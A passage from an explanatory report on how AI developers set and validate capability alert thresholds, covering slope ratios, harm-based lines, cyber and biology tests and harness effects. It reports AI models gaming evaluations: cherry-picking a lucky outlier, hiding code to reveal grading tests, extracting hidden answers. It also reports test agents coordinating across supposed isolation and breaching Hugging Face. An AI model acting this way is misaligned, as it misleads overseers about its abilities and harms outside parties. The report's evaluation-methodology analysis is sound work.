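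Google sensibly compares the new version with the last one it assessed in this way. Suppose Alder, the imaginary company from the earlier example, reassesses a model whenever it gains five points, and each update adds two. If Alder compared each update with the one before, it would never run the tests again, however capable the model became. The third update is six points ahead of the last assessed version, so comparing those two triggers a new assessment.

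Google describes the required change in words and lets its staff decide how large a gain counts as "material". Anthropic's earlier policy used numbers, requiring a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for more efficient training methods) or after six months of fine-tuning and other improvements.

By September 2026 Anthropic had described a different approach. It evaluates several snapshots of a model during training, then bases its decision on the version it intends to release and the trend leading up to it. With each release, it publishes a system card to explain how the model changes its latest risk report, which covers all its models. If a model is no more capable than the most capable one so far, Anthropic may skip laborious tests such as uplift trials.

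Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 was no more capable than Claude Mythos 5 in biology, and therefore ran only automated tests on it. Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 on those tests, or slightly better. For example, it scored 0.59 on a virology test that includes images, while Mythos 5 scored 0.56.

Anthropic's evidence that Mythos 5 was nevertheless stronger came partly from a small experiment in which both models had to plan and carry out a 24-hour protein design project with a $10,000 budget and deliver 30 designs. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early version of Opus 5 tried twice, at different effort settings. It delivered 17 unranked designs in one attempt, after dropping part of the goal, and none in the other, because it got stuck checking its own work.

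A developer can notice this sort of difference even when a benchmark might not show it. But the company compared only one run with Mythos 5 and two with Opus 5, and it used the comparison to justify a lighter set of tests. If a developer wrongly concludes that a new model is weaker than an old one, it also gathers less of the evidence that could correct the mistake.

### Anthropic's slope ratio

So far the comparisons have been between one model and another. Anthropic also compares the speed of its progress with its own earlier speed. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic introduced a "slope ratio", which is

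$$\text{slope ratio} = \frac{\text{index points gained per year, recent models}}{\text{index points gained per year, earlier models}}$$

The company starts from Epoch AI's capability index, adds its internal benchmarks, and plots its own models' scores over time. It keeps only the best-scoring configuration of each model and leaves out models that did not advance its frontier.

It then picks one model as a breakpoint and fits one straight line to the period before that model and another to the period after. The slope ratio is the slope of the later line divided by that of the earlier one. A ratio of 1 means progress has continued at the same pace, and a ratio of 2 means the pace has doubled.

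If Alder and Birch release models at regular intervals, Alder's ratio is about 6 (a gain of 19 points after gains of 3) and Birch's is 1. The measure detects the change in Alder's progress very well but, like the developer-specific rule in the earlier example, could miss Birch's steady rise past the critical level.

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic got slope ratios between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on which of the three preceding models served as the breakpoint. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, the slope rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8. With the break at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4. Only two months separated Opus 4.6 from Mythos Preview, so the second calculation extrapolates an annual rate from a two-month gain. If Anthropic had announced the same model two months later, the slope after the break would have been roughly half as steep.

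Another measure of the jump is how far Mythos Preview lay above the line through the earlier models. In its card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic put the gap at 5.8 points. The line was rising by 13.6 points a year, so the gap equals about five months of extra progress. That is still a notable jump, though less dramatic than a fourfold acceleration.

Anthropic tested the result by removing groups of benchmarks and models to see whether the ratio changed much. It also recalculated the index as of each earlier release date, using only the data available then, to check whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend when it first appeared. The upward bend remained, but its size varied considerably with the data and methods. Anthropic's main concern was the choice of benchmarks, most of which were too easy for Mythos Preview, making the model's score quite uncertain.

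The slope ratio uses Anthropic's own record as the baseline but measures it on a partly pooled scale. A developer can use other companies' results this way to work out how hard a test is without basing its alert on their progress. Most of the roughly 300 models used to fit the scale came from Epoch AI's public data, including models from other companies, while most of the hundreds of benchmarks were internal. Few tests and models link the two sets of data, and Anthropic warns that its scores aren't directly comparable with the public index.

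### Why the trend bent upwards

Anthropic cares about the pace of progress because AI systems could speed up the development of more capable AI systems, creating a feedback loop. Under its policy, a model reaches the threshold for automated AI research if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons related to the automation of research, for example if it doubles in speed, so that roughly two years of progress happen in one.

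Faster progress doesn't prove that AI is the cause, since a company can also speed up by hiring people or buying computing power. Anthropic therefore uses the trend mainly to rule out the danger. If overall progress has not accelerated, AI is probably not speeding it up. If progress has accelerated, the company has to find out why. This reasoning is sensible but can fail, because AI could be offsetting a slowdown from other causes.

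For Mythos Preview, Anthropic concluded that AI had not caused a doubling. It interviewed the people behind the improvements it could identify, and they attributed those improvements to human research done without significant help from the models of the time. Anthropic calls this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it can least substantiate in public, because the details are commercially sensitive. It gave external reviewers more information.

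Anthropic also argued that a jump in the trend at Mythos Preview could only reflect help from earlier models, so it would not show how much Mythos Preview itself speeds up research.

The most disputed evidence came from a staff survey. Technical employees estimated how much more productive they were with Mythos Preview than with no AI assistance, and the geometric mean of their answers was about four times. Anthropic replied that progress also depends on computing power, because researchers have to test promising ideas at scale. It estimated that overall AI progress had sped up by less than a factor of two, and that a doubling would require roughly ten times the uplift found in the survey.

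The company investigated early reports that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions by itself and found that the contributions were smaller than first reported. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out a method that a person had specified.

Anthropic relied most on the everyday experience of its staff, who used the model extensively and found that it was not close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones. In one session, the model ran about 160 extra experiments on unchanged code to get a lucky measurement, then recorded a random outlier as a new best. In a survey of 18 people, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four more thought there was an even chance that it could after three months of work on its tools. Anthropic was less confident in its conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

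Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objects that outsiders cannot check much of this. At the time, the public knew almost nothing about the survey, not even the exact question. "Four times more productive" could mean that staff finish their current tasks four times faster. It could also mean that AI helps as much as making everything they do four times faster, including meetings and thinking, which would be far more important.

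Redwood Research then calculated what a real fourfold speed-up of all work would do. Its author assumes that about two thirds of AI progress comes from better methods and one third from larger training runs. If staff work $L$ times faster and the computing power available for experiments stays the same, the overall speed-up is approximately

$$\frac{2}{3} L^{0.55} + \frac{1}{3}$$

With $L = 4$ this gives about 1.75, close to Anthropic's threshold. Overall progress would double if staff worked about 5.3 times faster, whereas Anthropic's estimate implies they would have to work roughly 40 times faster.

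The exponent of 0.55 is a guess. The author also considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. With those values, a fourfold speed-up at work gives an overall speed-up of about 1.3 or 2.1. So people who agreed on the survey result could still disagree about whether the company had crossed its threshold.

But Redwood Research doesn't claim that Anthropic had crossed it. The best guess in its post was that AI made staff about 1.55 times faster, which by the same formula would speed up progress by a factor of only about 1.2. Redwood objects that Anthropic drew an important conclusion from a survey and a model of progress that outsiders could not examine. It suggests that Anthropic publish its model or let a third party review it, and that independent researchers conduct the surveys and interviews.

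Redwood Research also rejects the argument that the trend only reflects past models, because if weaker models had already produced a large acceleration, a stronger model should produce an even larger one. This objection seems right. Anthropic is correct about what the slope measures, but its argument gives little reassurance about the model it was assessing. If the interviews were wrong and AI had caused the bend, the newer model would be more worrying.

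Anthropic has since answered part of the criticism. In its card for Opus 4.7, it explained that the productivity survey was an informal, voluntary Slack poll with 130 responses, and warned that quick answers to such a question are unlikely to be reliable. This makes the fourfold figure less alarming, but also makes the survey weaker evidence for anything else. In July 2026, Anthropic stated that, for competitive reasons, it publishes only limited information on its internal measures.

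### The models released in July and September 2026

If Mythos Preview had started a feedback loop, later models should have scored further above the old trend. Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 were both on the trend. Opus 5, in July, was the first Opus model to score above it, at 162.1 (95% confidence interval 158.0 to 167.3). That was nominally the highest score Anthropic had measured, but Mythos 5 scored 161.3 and the two models' intervals overlap almost completely.

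Anthropic didn't interpret this as a further acceleration, though it called the evidence inconclusive. It treated Opus 5 as not advancing the frontier, so the new score left the slope ratio unchanged. Its internal measures showed that AI was speeding up its work, mostly in engineering and less in research judgement, but not enough to double the overall pace of progress. Staff had not adopted Opus 5 as quickly as Anthropic would expect if the model were much more useful for research than Mythos 5.

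The index needs some upkeep to serve as a baseline. R&D World reported a score of 155.5 for Opus 4.8, taken from Anthropic's card for that model. Anthropic had calculated that score from only 11 benchmarks, compared with 40 for Opus 5 and 67 for Mythos 5. Each time Anthropic adds models and tests, it recalculates the whole scale, and older models' scores shift slightly. A developer that set its alert at a particular score would have to recalculate the threshold too.

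In its September 1 assessment of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic again found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress due to AI. It also judged that the model was not close to replacing Anthropic's researchers and engineers.

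## The case for fixing thresholds by potential harm, and how a threshold is validated

Comparing a new model with earlier ones shows how unusual it is, but not whether it is dangerous. If every leading model could already help someone build a biological weapon, another model with the same ability would look normal against both a pooled baseline and its developer's own. Supporters of the third view therefore want developers to base the threshold on the harm a model could do.

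Older industries set some of their limits this way. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) explains that the UK nuclear industry treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant each year as "unacceptable" and one below 1 in a million as "broadly acceptable". These limits don't depend on how risky other plants are. AI developers mostly set limits on a model's capabilities instead, because nobody can reliably estimate the yearly probability that a particular model will contribute to a catastrophe. They then have to explain why a given capability would be dangerous and how a test could detect it.

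### From a harm to a test score

To derive a threshold, the developer starts with a scenario in which a model contributes to severe harm. It identifies the tasks that hold attackers back in that scenario and decides how well a model would have to do them to help attackers substantially. It then builds a test of that ability and chooses the score at which it would consider a model dangerous.

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, followed most of these steps at Google DeepMind. They examined more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with Google's records of other incidents, and chose seven common types of attack. These range from phishing, which tricks people into giving attackers access, to attacks on previously unknown software flaws. The researchers compare this collection to the basket of goods that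 economists use to measure inflation, and both need updating as habits change.

To find out what makes attacks difficult, the researchers studied thirteen very damaging ones from 2010 onwards, including the Stuxnet sabotage program and the WannaCry ransomware. Ten of Google's experts in offensive security estimated how many days each phase of an attack would take a typical Google security expert without AI, and what else the attacker would have to pay for. The researchers converted the days into money at a salary of $500,000. They called a phase a bottleneck if it accounted for at least 10% of an attack's total cost.

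| Phase of the attack | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck, out of 13 | Average share of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Building the attack tools | 9 | 36% |
| Gathering information about the target | 7 | 19% |
| Carrying out the attack's purpose, such as stealing data | 5 | 18% |
| Exploiting a flaw to get in | 4 | 10% |
| Delivering the tools to the target | 4 | 8% |
| Controlling the tools from outside | 3 | 6% |
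| Installing the tools | 2 | 3% |

These shares allow a rough estimate of how much a model could help. If phase $i$ makes up a share $s_i$ of the cost and the model removes a fraction $r_i$ of the work in that phase, the attack costs

$$1 - \sum_i s_i r_i$$

times as much as before. A model that removed nine tenths of the work of building tools would cut the cost by about a third. If it also removed nine tenths of the work of gathering information, the cost would fall by about half. But a model that could only install tools would save an attacker 3% at most, however good it was at that.

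The developer should therefore concentrate its tests on the phases where a model could save attackers the most. Rodriguez and colleagues found that existing tests covered exploiting flaws much more than gathering information or avoiding detection.

Their own test consists of 50 capture-the-flag challenges that an outside company had kept private, so they could not have been in the models' training data. These appear to be the same challenges that later set off the alert for Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of the 50, including one of the 12 hardest. Its success rate was highest for avoiding detection, at 40%, and lowest for exploiting flaws, at about 6%. The researchers judged that it could not give attackers any breakthrough abilities.

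They did not specify a score at which a model would become dangerous, and that is the hardest step. A model that solves 30% of the challenges on building malicious software may save an attacker much less than 30% of the work, because it may have solved only the easiest challenges and the attacker would still need an expert for the rest. The cost estimates can also understate the danger, because they assume an attacker as skilled as a typical security expert at Google. To someone without those skills or a way to hire an expert, a model that can exploit flaws may be worth far more than the 10% in the table.

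The estimates are also based on few cases. Carrying out an attack's purpose cost $525,000 on average, but only $16,500 without the SolarWinds attack.

Once a developer has settled on a critical score, it can use past results to place the alert threshold. If $K$ is the critical score, $g$ the largest gain it expects before the next test and $e$ an allowance for measurement error, the alert threshold should be no higher than

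$$A = K - g - e$$

In the earlier example, the analysis of harm put the critical score at 90, and Birch's own record showed that each new model gained 12 points. With an allowance of 3 points for error, Birch should set its alert at 75 or below. In practice there is no standard buffer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists the distance between evaluations and thresholds among the points on which developers' frameworks differ.

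### Human experts as a yardstick

One way to choose the critical score is to give people the same test. Suppose an attack requires an experienced security specialist, and such specialists typically solve 7 of the 12 hardest challenges in a day. A model that also solves 7 might be able to replace the specialist, so 7 is a reasonable candidate for the critical score. Rodriguez and colleagues used people as a looser reference, rating a challenge "easy" if someone with limited experience could solve it and "hard" if it would challenge even an experienced practitioner.

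A human baseline, unlike the industry average, doesn't rise when models improve. It is also clearly connected to the harm, because we know from real attacks what experienced specialists can do.

The comparison is less informative when a model does better than the experts. A biologist who can answer difficult questions about laboratory work has usually also done that work, whereas a model has not. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that leading models already outperform experts on several biology benchmarks, but that these benchmarks don't measure hands-on skill or whether a beginner can use the model's advice.

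A model can also be dangerous without matching an expert. An attacker who can cheaply run it against thousands of networks may not mind if it breaks into only one in fifty. The expert baseline depends on which experts took the test, how long they had and what tools they could use. A model that does far worse than human experts on every key task in a threat scenario, even after many attempts, is probably not dangerous in that scenario, but one that does better than that needs further study.

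### Yellow and red lines

Researchers in China have developed a system that separates early warnings from limits. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) proposed a "yellow line" as an early-warning threshold. Models below it would need only basic testing, and those above it more rigorous checks. In July 2025 the nonprofit Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a risk management framework with yellow lines and red lines. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that one of the framework's red lines for biology is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". The framework names benchmarks for testing this, including WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench.

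A red line marks an unacceptable outcome, and a yellow line marks a concrete scenario that could lead to it. To draw the lines, developers consider where the model will operate, who or what could cause harm with it, and which abilities would make the harm possible. A model that crosses a yellow line needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release, which is a stricter consequence than crossing Google's alert threshold has. If a model crosses a red line, the developer suspends the model's development or release until the risk is low enough.

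Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applied the lines to 18 models from seven developers. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks. Most crossed the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation. In biology and chemistry, the laboratory could not rule out that most models had crossed the yellow line, and concluded that it needed a more detailed threat analysis. Those results are now out of date. In August 2026 the newsletter AI Safety in China reported that risk indices on Concordia AI's monitoring platform had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

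The same lines applied to all seven developers' models, so harm-based thresholds can provide a common standard, as a pooled baseline does. They can also take account of how a developer releases its model, which test scores don't measure. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) adapts the yellow and red lines to models whose parameters anyone can download. After such a release, the developer can't monitor how people use the model or withdraw it, and attackers can remove its safeguards through further training.

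Tse and colleagues therefore argue that an open-weight model should count as crossing a threshold at a lower level of ability than a model available only through a company's service. They also want developers to test the most dangerous version of an open-weight model that a well-resourced attacker could make. Two models with the same test score could then need different alert thresholds, and that difference would be hard to justify from past scores alone.

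Under the same framework, the threshold also depends on how well society can withstand the harm. For example, if companies that make DNA to order check every order for dangerous sequences, a model's advice on biology may be less useful to an attacker. Better defences could justify raising the threshold, just as worse ones could justify lowering it. This is reasonable but hard to quantify. Tse and colleagues recommend an overall judgement instead of a separate test for each factor, so two careful teams could reach quite different thresholds for the same model.

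Assessing marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what is already available, also brings back comparisons with other models. If attackers can easily get the same help elsewhere, one more model with that ability adds little risk. To judge this, a developer has to know what other companies' models can do, which is much the same information that goes into a pooled baseline.

Marginal risk also creates a loophole, because each release may add only a little risk to the one before while the total rises a great deal over several releases. Tse and colleagues acknowledge this problem and ask developers to check periodically whether accumulated gains in ability call for a different threshold. An absolute limit of the nuclear kind would not have this loophole.

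### What experts think of thresholds

Experts broadly support basing thresholds on an analysis of harm but doubt that current tests are good enough. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) invited 379 experts in autumn 2024, and 166 took part. Of those invited, 268 belonged to the OECD's network of AI experts, and the rest were other AI researchers. Participants rated 98 statements from -2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), though not everyone answered every question.

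| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| The limits of current tests make capability thresholds hard to set and evaluate | 1.21 |
| A lack of agreed threat models makes capability thresholds hard to set | 1.06 |
| Capability thresholds should be based on threat models | 1.05 |
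| Capability thresholds should be based on studies of human uplift | 0.61 |
| Capability thresholds should be based on limits for acceptable risk | 0.54 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | -1.43 |

A threat model describes how a harm could come about, so the fifth statement is close to the third view. Experts agreed with that statement about as strongly as they agreed that the field lacks shared threat models. So they want developers to start from the harm, but many think the analysis of harm is still unsettled.

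Private-sector respondents were less enthusiastic about tying capability thresholds to acceptable risk, with an average rating of -0.08, compared with 0.70 for everyone else. They were also less worried about the limits of current tests. These differences may reflect self-interest, or people who run the tests may have more reason to trust them. The survey data can't distinguish between these explanations.

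The results on what should follow a warning support distinguishing an alert from a stop. Experts strongly agreed that a company should examine a system further before release if it exceeds a risk threshold (1.49). They were evenly balanced on whether exceeding one should automatically block release (0.00), mainly because they consider risk estimates unreliable.

The survey is weaker evidence on the choice between the three views. It did not offer comparison with earlier models as a way to justify a capability threshold, so supporters of either baseline could not choose it. The researchers also defined a capability threshold by a model's abilities and the safeguards they require, which is closer to a critical level than to an alert. Someone could consistently want both a harm-based critical level and an alert based on past results. Schuett and colleagues warn that the questions may have suggested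 to participants that thresholds are desirable.

### Ruling danger out and establishing it

Few tests are good at both ruling out danger and establishing it. To rule it out, a developer needs a test so easy that almost any dangerous model would pass. For example, a model that can't find a simple flaw in a short program almost certainly can't break into a well-protected company by itself. But many harmless models will pass too, so a pass proves very little. To establish danger, a developer needs a test so hard that almost no harmless model would pass, such as carrying out a complete attack on a realistic network. Failing such a test is only weak evidence of safety, since a dangerous model may fail because of bad luck, poor tools or an unusual obstacle.

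The numbers in the next table are invented. They assume that one model in ten is dangerous before any testing.

| Test | Dangerous models that pass | Harmless models that pass | Chance of danger after a fail | Chance of danger after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 40% | 0.9% | 21% |
| Hard | 50% | 1% | 5% | 85% |

If a model fails the easy test, the developer can be fairly confident that it is safe in this scenario. If it passes, the chance that it is dangerous is only about one in five, but that is high enough to justify more testing. Passing the hard test is much stronger evidence that a model is dangerous, but half of the dangerous models fail it.

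An alert threshold usually belongs on an easier test, which a developer can run often and cheaply. Developers may never run the harder tests on a model that raises no alert, so if the alert threshold were on the hard test in the table, half of the dangerous models would not be assessed further.

Google DeepMind's cyber tests follow this order, but when Gemini 3 Pro failed all of the harder tests, the company used that result as part of its case for ruling out danger. This reasoning holds only if a dangerous model would have solved at least one of them, and the failures alone can't show that.

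Both kinds of test also depend on elicitation. If elicitation is weak, a dangerous model may fail even the easy test, and the 95% in the table would be far too high.

### What would validate an alert threshold

An alert threshold is useful only if the test score tracks the harmful ability. The alert must also come early enough for the developer to respond before a model reaches the critical level, and false alarms must be rare enough that people still take the alert seriously.

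To check that a score tracks the harmful ability, a developer would compare several models' scores with how much each model helps people do the dangerous task or a safe version of it. If models with higher scores don't help more, the test is measuring something else.

Timing is harder to check because so few models have reached a critical level. A developer could test it on a milder milestone, for example by checking whether its alert would have gone off well before the first model completed a simple simulated attack. This would give some reason to trust the method, although the next stage of progress might go faster.

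False alarms are difficult to count as well. The developer has to know which models were harmless, but even a full assessment can be wrong. A developer that adds safeguards after an alert, and then sees no attack, may never learn whether the model was dangerous. Google's cyber alert has gone off for several Gemini models that the company then judged to be below the critical level. Those alerts may have been false alarms or useful early warnings, depending on how close the models were to that level.

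### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Hong and colleagues ran the kind of experiment that could connect biology test scores to real laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet. The companies had switched off the models' safety classifiers, which would otherwise have blocked some answers.

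Over eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions to work through five tasks that represent the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques or gave them protocols. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each participant was in.

The main measure was whether participants completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The difference is far too small to show that the models helped or hindered.

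Other results suggest a modest benefit. In the cell task, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, against 55.3% of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The group with models also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A later analysis of all the tasks combined estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

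The trial could easily have missed a large effect, because so few people finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rate they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The trial does show that a high score on a written test is not enough to conclude that a model greatly helps beginners. The researchers chose these models partly for their strong results on biology benchmarks. But participants often failed to get useful answers, and the models frequently gave them wrong DNA sequences or materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Someone who set a critical level at expert performance on those benchmarks would probably have thought the models more dangerous in a beginner's hands than this trial suggests.

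The trial can't show where on a benchmark the threshold should be. Participants could switch between models as they liked, and the researchers added new ones during the trial, so a particular score can't be matched with an amount of help. Matching them would take separate groups using models with different scores. By a standard calculation, detecting a doubling of the 6.6% completion rate would take roughly 320 people per group, about four times the size of this trial's groups. Comparing three models with a control group would take nearly 1,300 people in total.

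Hong and colleagues also caution against using their result as a worst-case estimate. The participants were beginners, and the trial didn't test what trained biologists could do with the same models. Newer models and better tools may help more. The trial also left out some real obstacles, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so its success rates can't be read directly as the probability of an attack.

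The trial raises a doubt about the derivation, which relies on experts to identify the difficult tasks. Beginners found growing cells much easier than the researchers had expected, while assembling DNA and producing a virus were harder. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted completion rates of 12% without models and 27% with them, both well above the actual results. If experts misjudge which tasks are difficult, a developer may carefully test the wrong skill.

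### OpenAI's cyber ratings and the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's ratings give a rare chance to check whether a warning came early enough. The company first treated a model as "High" for cybersecurity on February 5, 2026, as a precaution, according to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*. It placed Astra at the "Critical" level on September 1. If the High rating counts as a warning of Critical, the warning came about seven months ahead.

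Even with that much time, the company had not finished preparing. On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra and paused internal work on the model that didn't meet its strengthened controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. It rated Astra Critical only 25 days later. The announcement gave little early warning because it concerned the same model, which may already have had those abilities when OpenAI began to suspect them.

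OpenAI didn't design the High rating as an alert for the Critical level, and the definition of High doesn't specify how far it should be from Critical, so the seven-month interval was partly luck. It's also impossible to tell from one interval how much warning there will be with the next model. OpenAI decided both ratings itself.

A harder case came in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR's investigation, published on August 26, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages during a cybersecurity evaluation and that about 700 had joined the attack. The attack seemed to be aimed mainly at finding out how the evaluation was scored.

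OpenAI had known for five months that at least one of its models might significantly help attackers, but it did not announce that Astra might have Critical abilities until nearly four weeks after the breach. The timing matters because the breach happened during testing, when only a Critical rating requires safeguards.

The agents may have succeeded partly because the isolation was weak and so many of them worked together, so the breach doesn't prove that they had reached the Critical level. A test of one model working alone might not have predicted the breach, whatever the threshold, so it would be too simple to call this a missed alarm.

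The breach exposes a weakness in deriving thresholds from harm. Rodriguez and colleagues based their scenarios on people using AI to attack others, as in most real cases until then. But in July nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face. A developer can't derive a threshold from a scenario it hasn't considered, and a sudden jump from earlier models may be its only warning of an unexpected danger.

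## Whether test scores can be compared between developers

A sudden jump in scores can warn of an unexpected danger only if the scores before and after it are comparable. With a pooled baseline, scores must also be comparable between developers. If two developers both report 70% on a cyber test, a pooled rule treats their models as equally capable, even if one model had better tools and ten times as many attempts.

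A capability index also depends, less obviously, on every company having run the same test, because it gives each benchmark a single difficulty. When a company makes the test easier for its own model, the index counts the higher score as greater ability. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that developers run and score benchmarks inconsistently, and that this complicates comparisons unless someone carefully standardises the tests.

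### Two harnesses, one model

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules and how to win by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for one model with two harnesses, published on the same day. The Standard harness is the same for every company and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

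| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra's best scores with the two harnesses were 62.7% and 99.9%, but they come from different effort settings. At maximum effort, changing the harness made a difference of 36 points. No fixed correction could convert one harness's scores into the other's, because raising the effort from low to maximum adds 45 points with the Standard harness and less than one with the adapter. Giving every company the same budget wouldn't have helped either, because the higher-scoring run at maximum effort cost less than the other, about $17,000 compared with about $26,000.

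If developers had agreed to examine any model that scored above 80% on this test, Astra would have set off the alert with one harness but not the other.

A threshold calculated from mixed results can even be impossible to reach. Suppose five companies have models exactly as good as Astra. Three use the Standard harness and report 62.7%, while two use an adapter and report 98.6%. The average is 77% and the standard deviation is about 18 points, so an alert threshold two standard deviations above the average would be about 112%.

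A developer could try to cover the difference by widening its safety buffer. In the earlier example, the critical score was 90 and Birch expected a gain of 12 points before the next test. Allowing another 36 points for the harness would put the alert threshold at 42. Models in that example averaged 60, so nearly all of them would trigger the alert.

Much of the coverage of Astra's launch mixed such results by comparing its 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that Sol's score came from the Standard harness and that TNW had itself printed the comparison without mentioning this.

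OpenAI had already objected to the generic harness in July. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the harness deleted Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time, and discarded the oldest moves once the history became too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. If ARC-AGI-3 had the same slope as the original ARC-AGI in Epoch AI's index, that rise would equal almost 7 index points. By comparison, Mythos Preview's jump was 5.8 points above the trend on Anthropic's version of the index.

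OpenAI wants tests to use the settings that its customers use. ARC Prize now reports results from both a common, minimal harness, which it considers the fairest way to compare companies, and the developer's own harness, which it considers a better guide to what a model can do with the features built for it. The developer's harness seems better for judging how close a model is to a critical level, since an attacker would use the best tools available. But a pooled threshold needs the common harness, because a company that chooses its own can influence its score.

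### Elicitation and attempts

Even with the same harness, one company may let its model work longer than another does, or spend more time improving the prompts. In outside cyber tests of Claude Mythos Preview, described in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), performance was still rising when the model reached the limit on how much text it could process, so the result is a lower bound on what the model can do. If two testers stop at different limits, they get different lower bounds, and the average of those bounds doesn't measure typical ability.

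The number of attempts allowed per task affects comparisons between developers, just as it affects comparisons within one company. A model with a one in five chance of solving each task on any attempt will average 20% with one attempt per task, but 89% if it gets ten attempts and any success counts.

An outsider can't convert between single-attempt and ten-attempt scores without the results for each task. A model that averages 20% on single attempts might always solve the same fifth of the tasks and never the rest, in which case allowing ten attempts would leave its score at 20%.

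### Questions seen in training

A model that solves half of the tasks it has never seen will score 60% instead of 50% if a fifth of the test was in its training data and it recalls those answers. A leak of that size could push a model over a pooled threshold or, if several companies have the same problem, raise the threshold for everyone. Companies train on different data, so a leak may raise one model's score and not another's, and outsiders usually can't inspect the data to find out.

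Private tests reduce this risk. One of Anthropic's biology tests, for example, asks a model to design RNA sequences using unpublished data. An outside company, Dyno, grades the designs by the same rubric it applies to people who take the test. However, if every developer has its own private test, there are no common scores to pool.

### What counts as a success

Graders also have to decide what to do when a model cheats. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a skilled person would need for the software tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its usual harness. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

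| How METR counts cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Under METR's usual rule, the whole interval would lie below a pooled alert threshold of 50 hours, so Sol would not trigger an alert. Under either of the other rules, the central estimate would exceed the threshold, even though the model and its answers are the same in every row. METR considers none of the figures a robust measurement, so it relied partly on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared to judge that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models.

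Leaving out the dishonest attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which is why the middle interval is so wide.

Other testers use different rules. Mythos Preview also cheated in some of Anthropic's tests, for instance by training a forecasting model on the data the grader used to evaluate it. Anthropic excluded attempts that failed its checks, but Google DeepMind counted the two challenges that Gemini 3 Pro solved with shortcuts.

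A single rule for scoring cheating might not suit every test. A model that steals the answer to a research problem hasn't shown that it can do research. But stealing hidden source code is close to the ability that a cyber test is meant to detect, so scoring it as a failure could hide the danger. METR also suspects that prompts and task wording affect how often models cheat, so even testers who grade the same way could get different results.

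### Perplexity and bits per byte

Pachocki's proposal to compare models by perplexity avoids most of these problems, because having models only predict a fixed text requires no tools and gives them no opportunity to cheat. But log-perplexity is an average per token, and companies split text into tokens differently, so their models' scores are not directly comparable.

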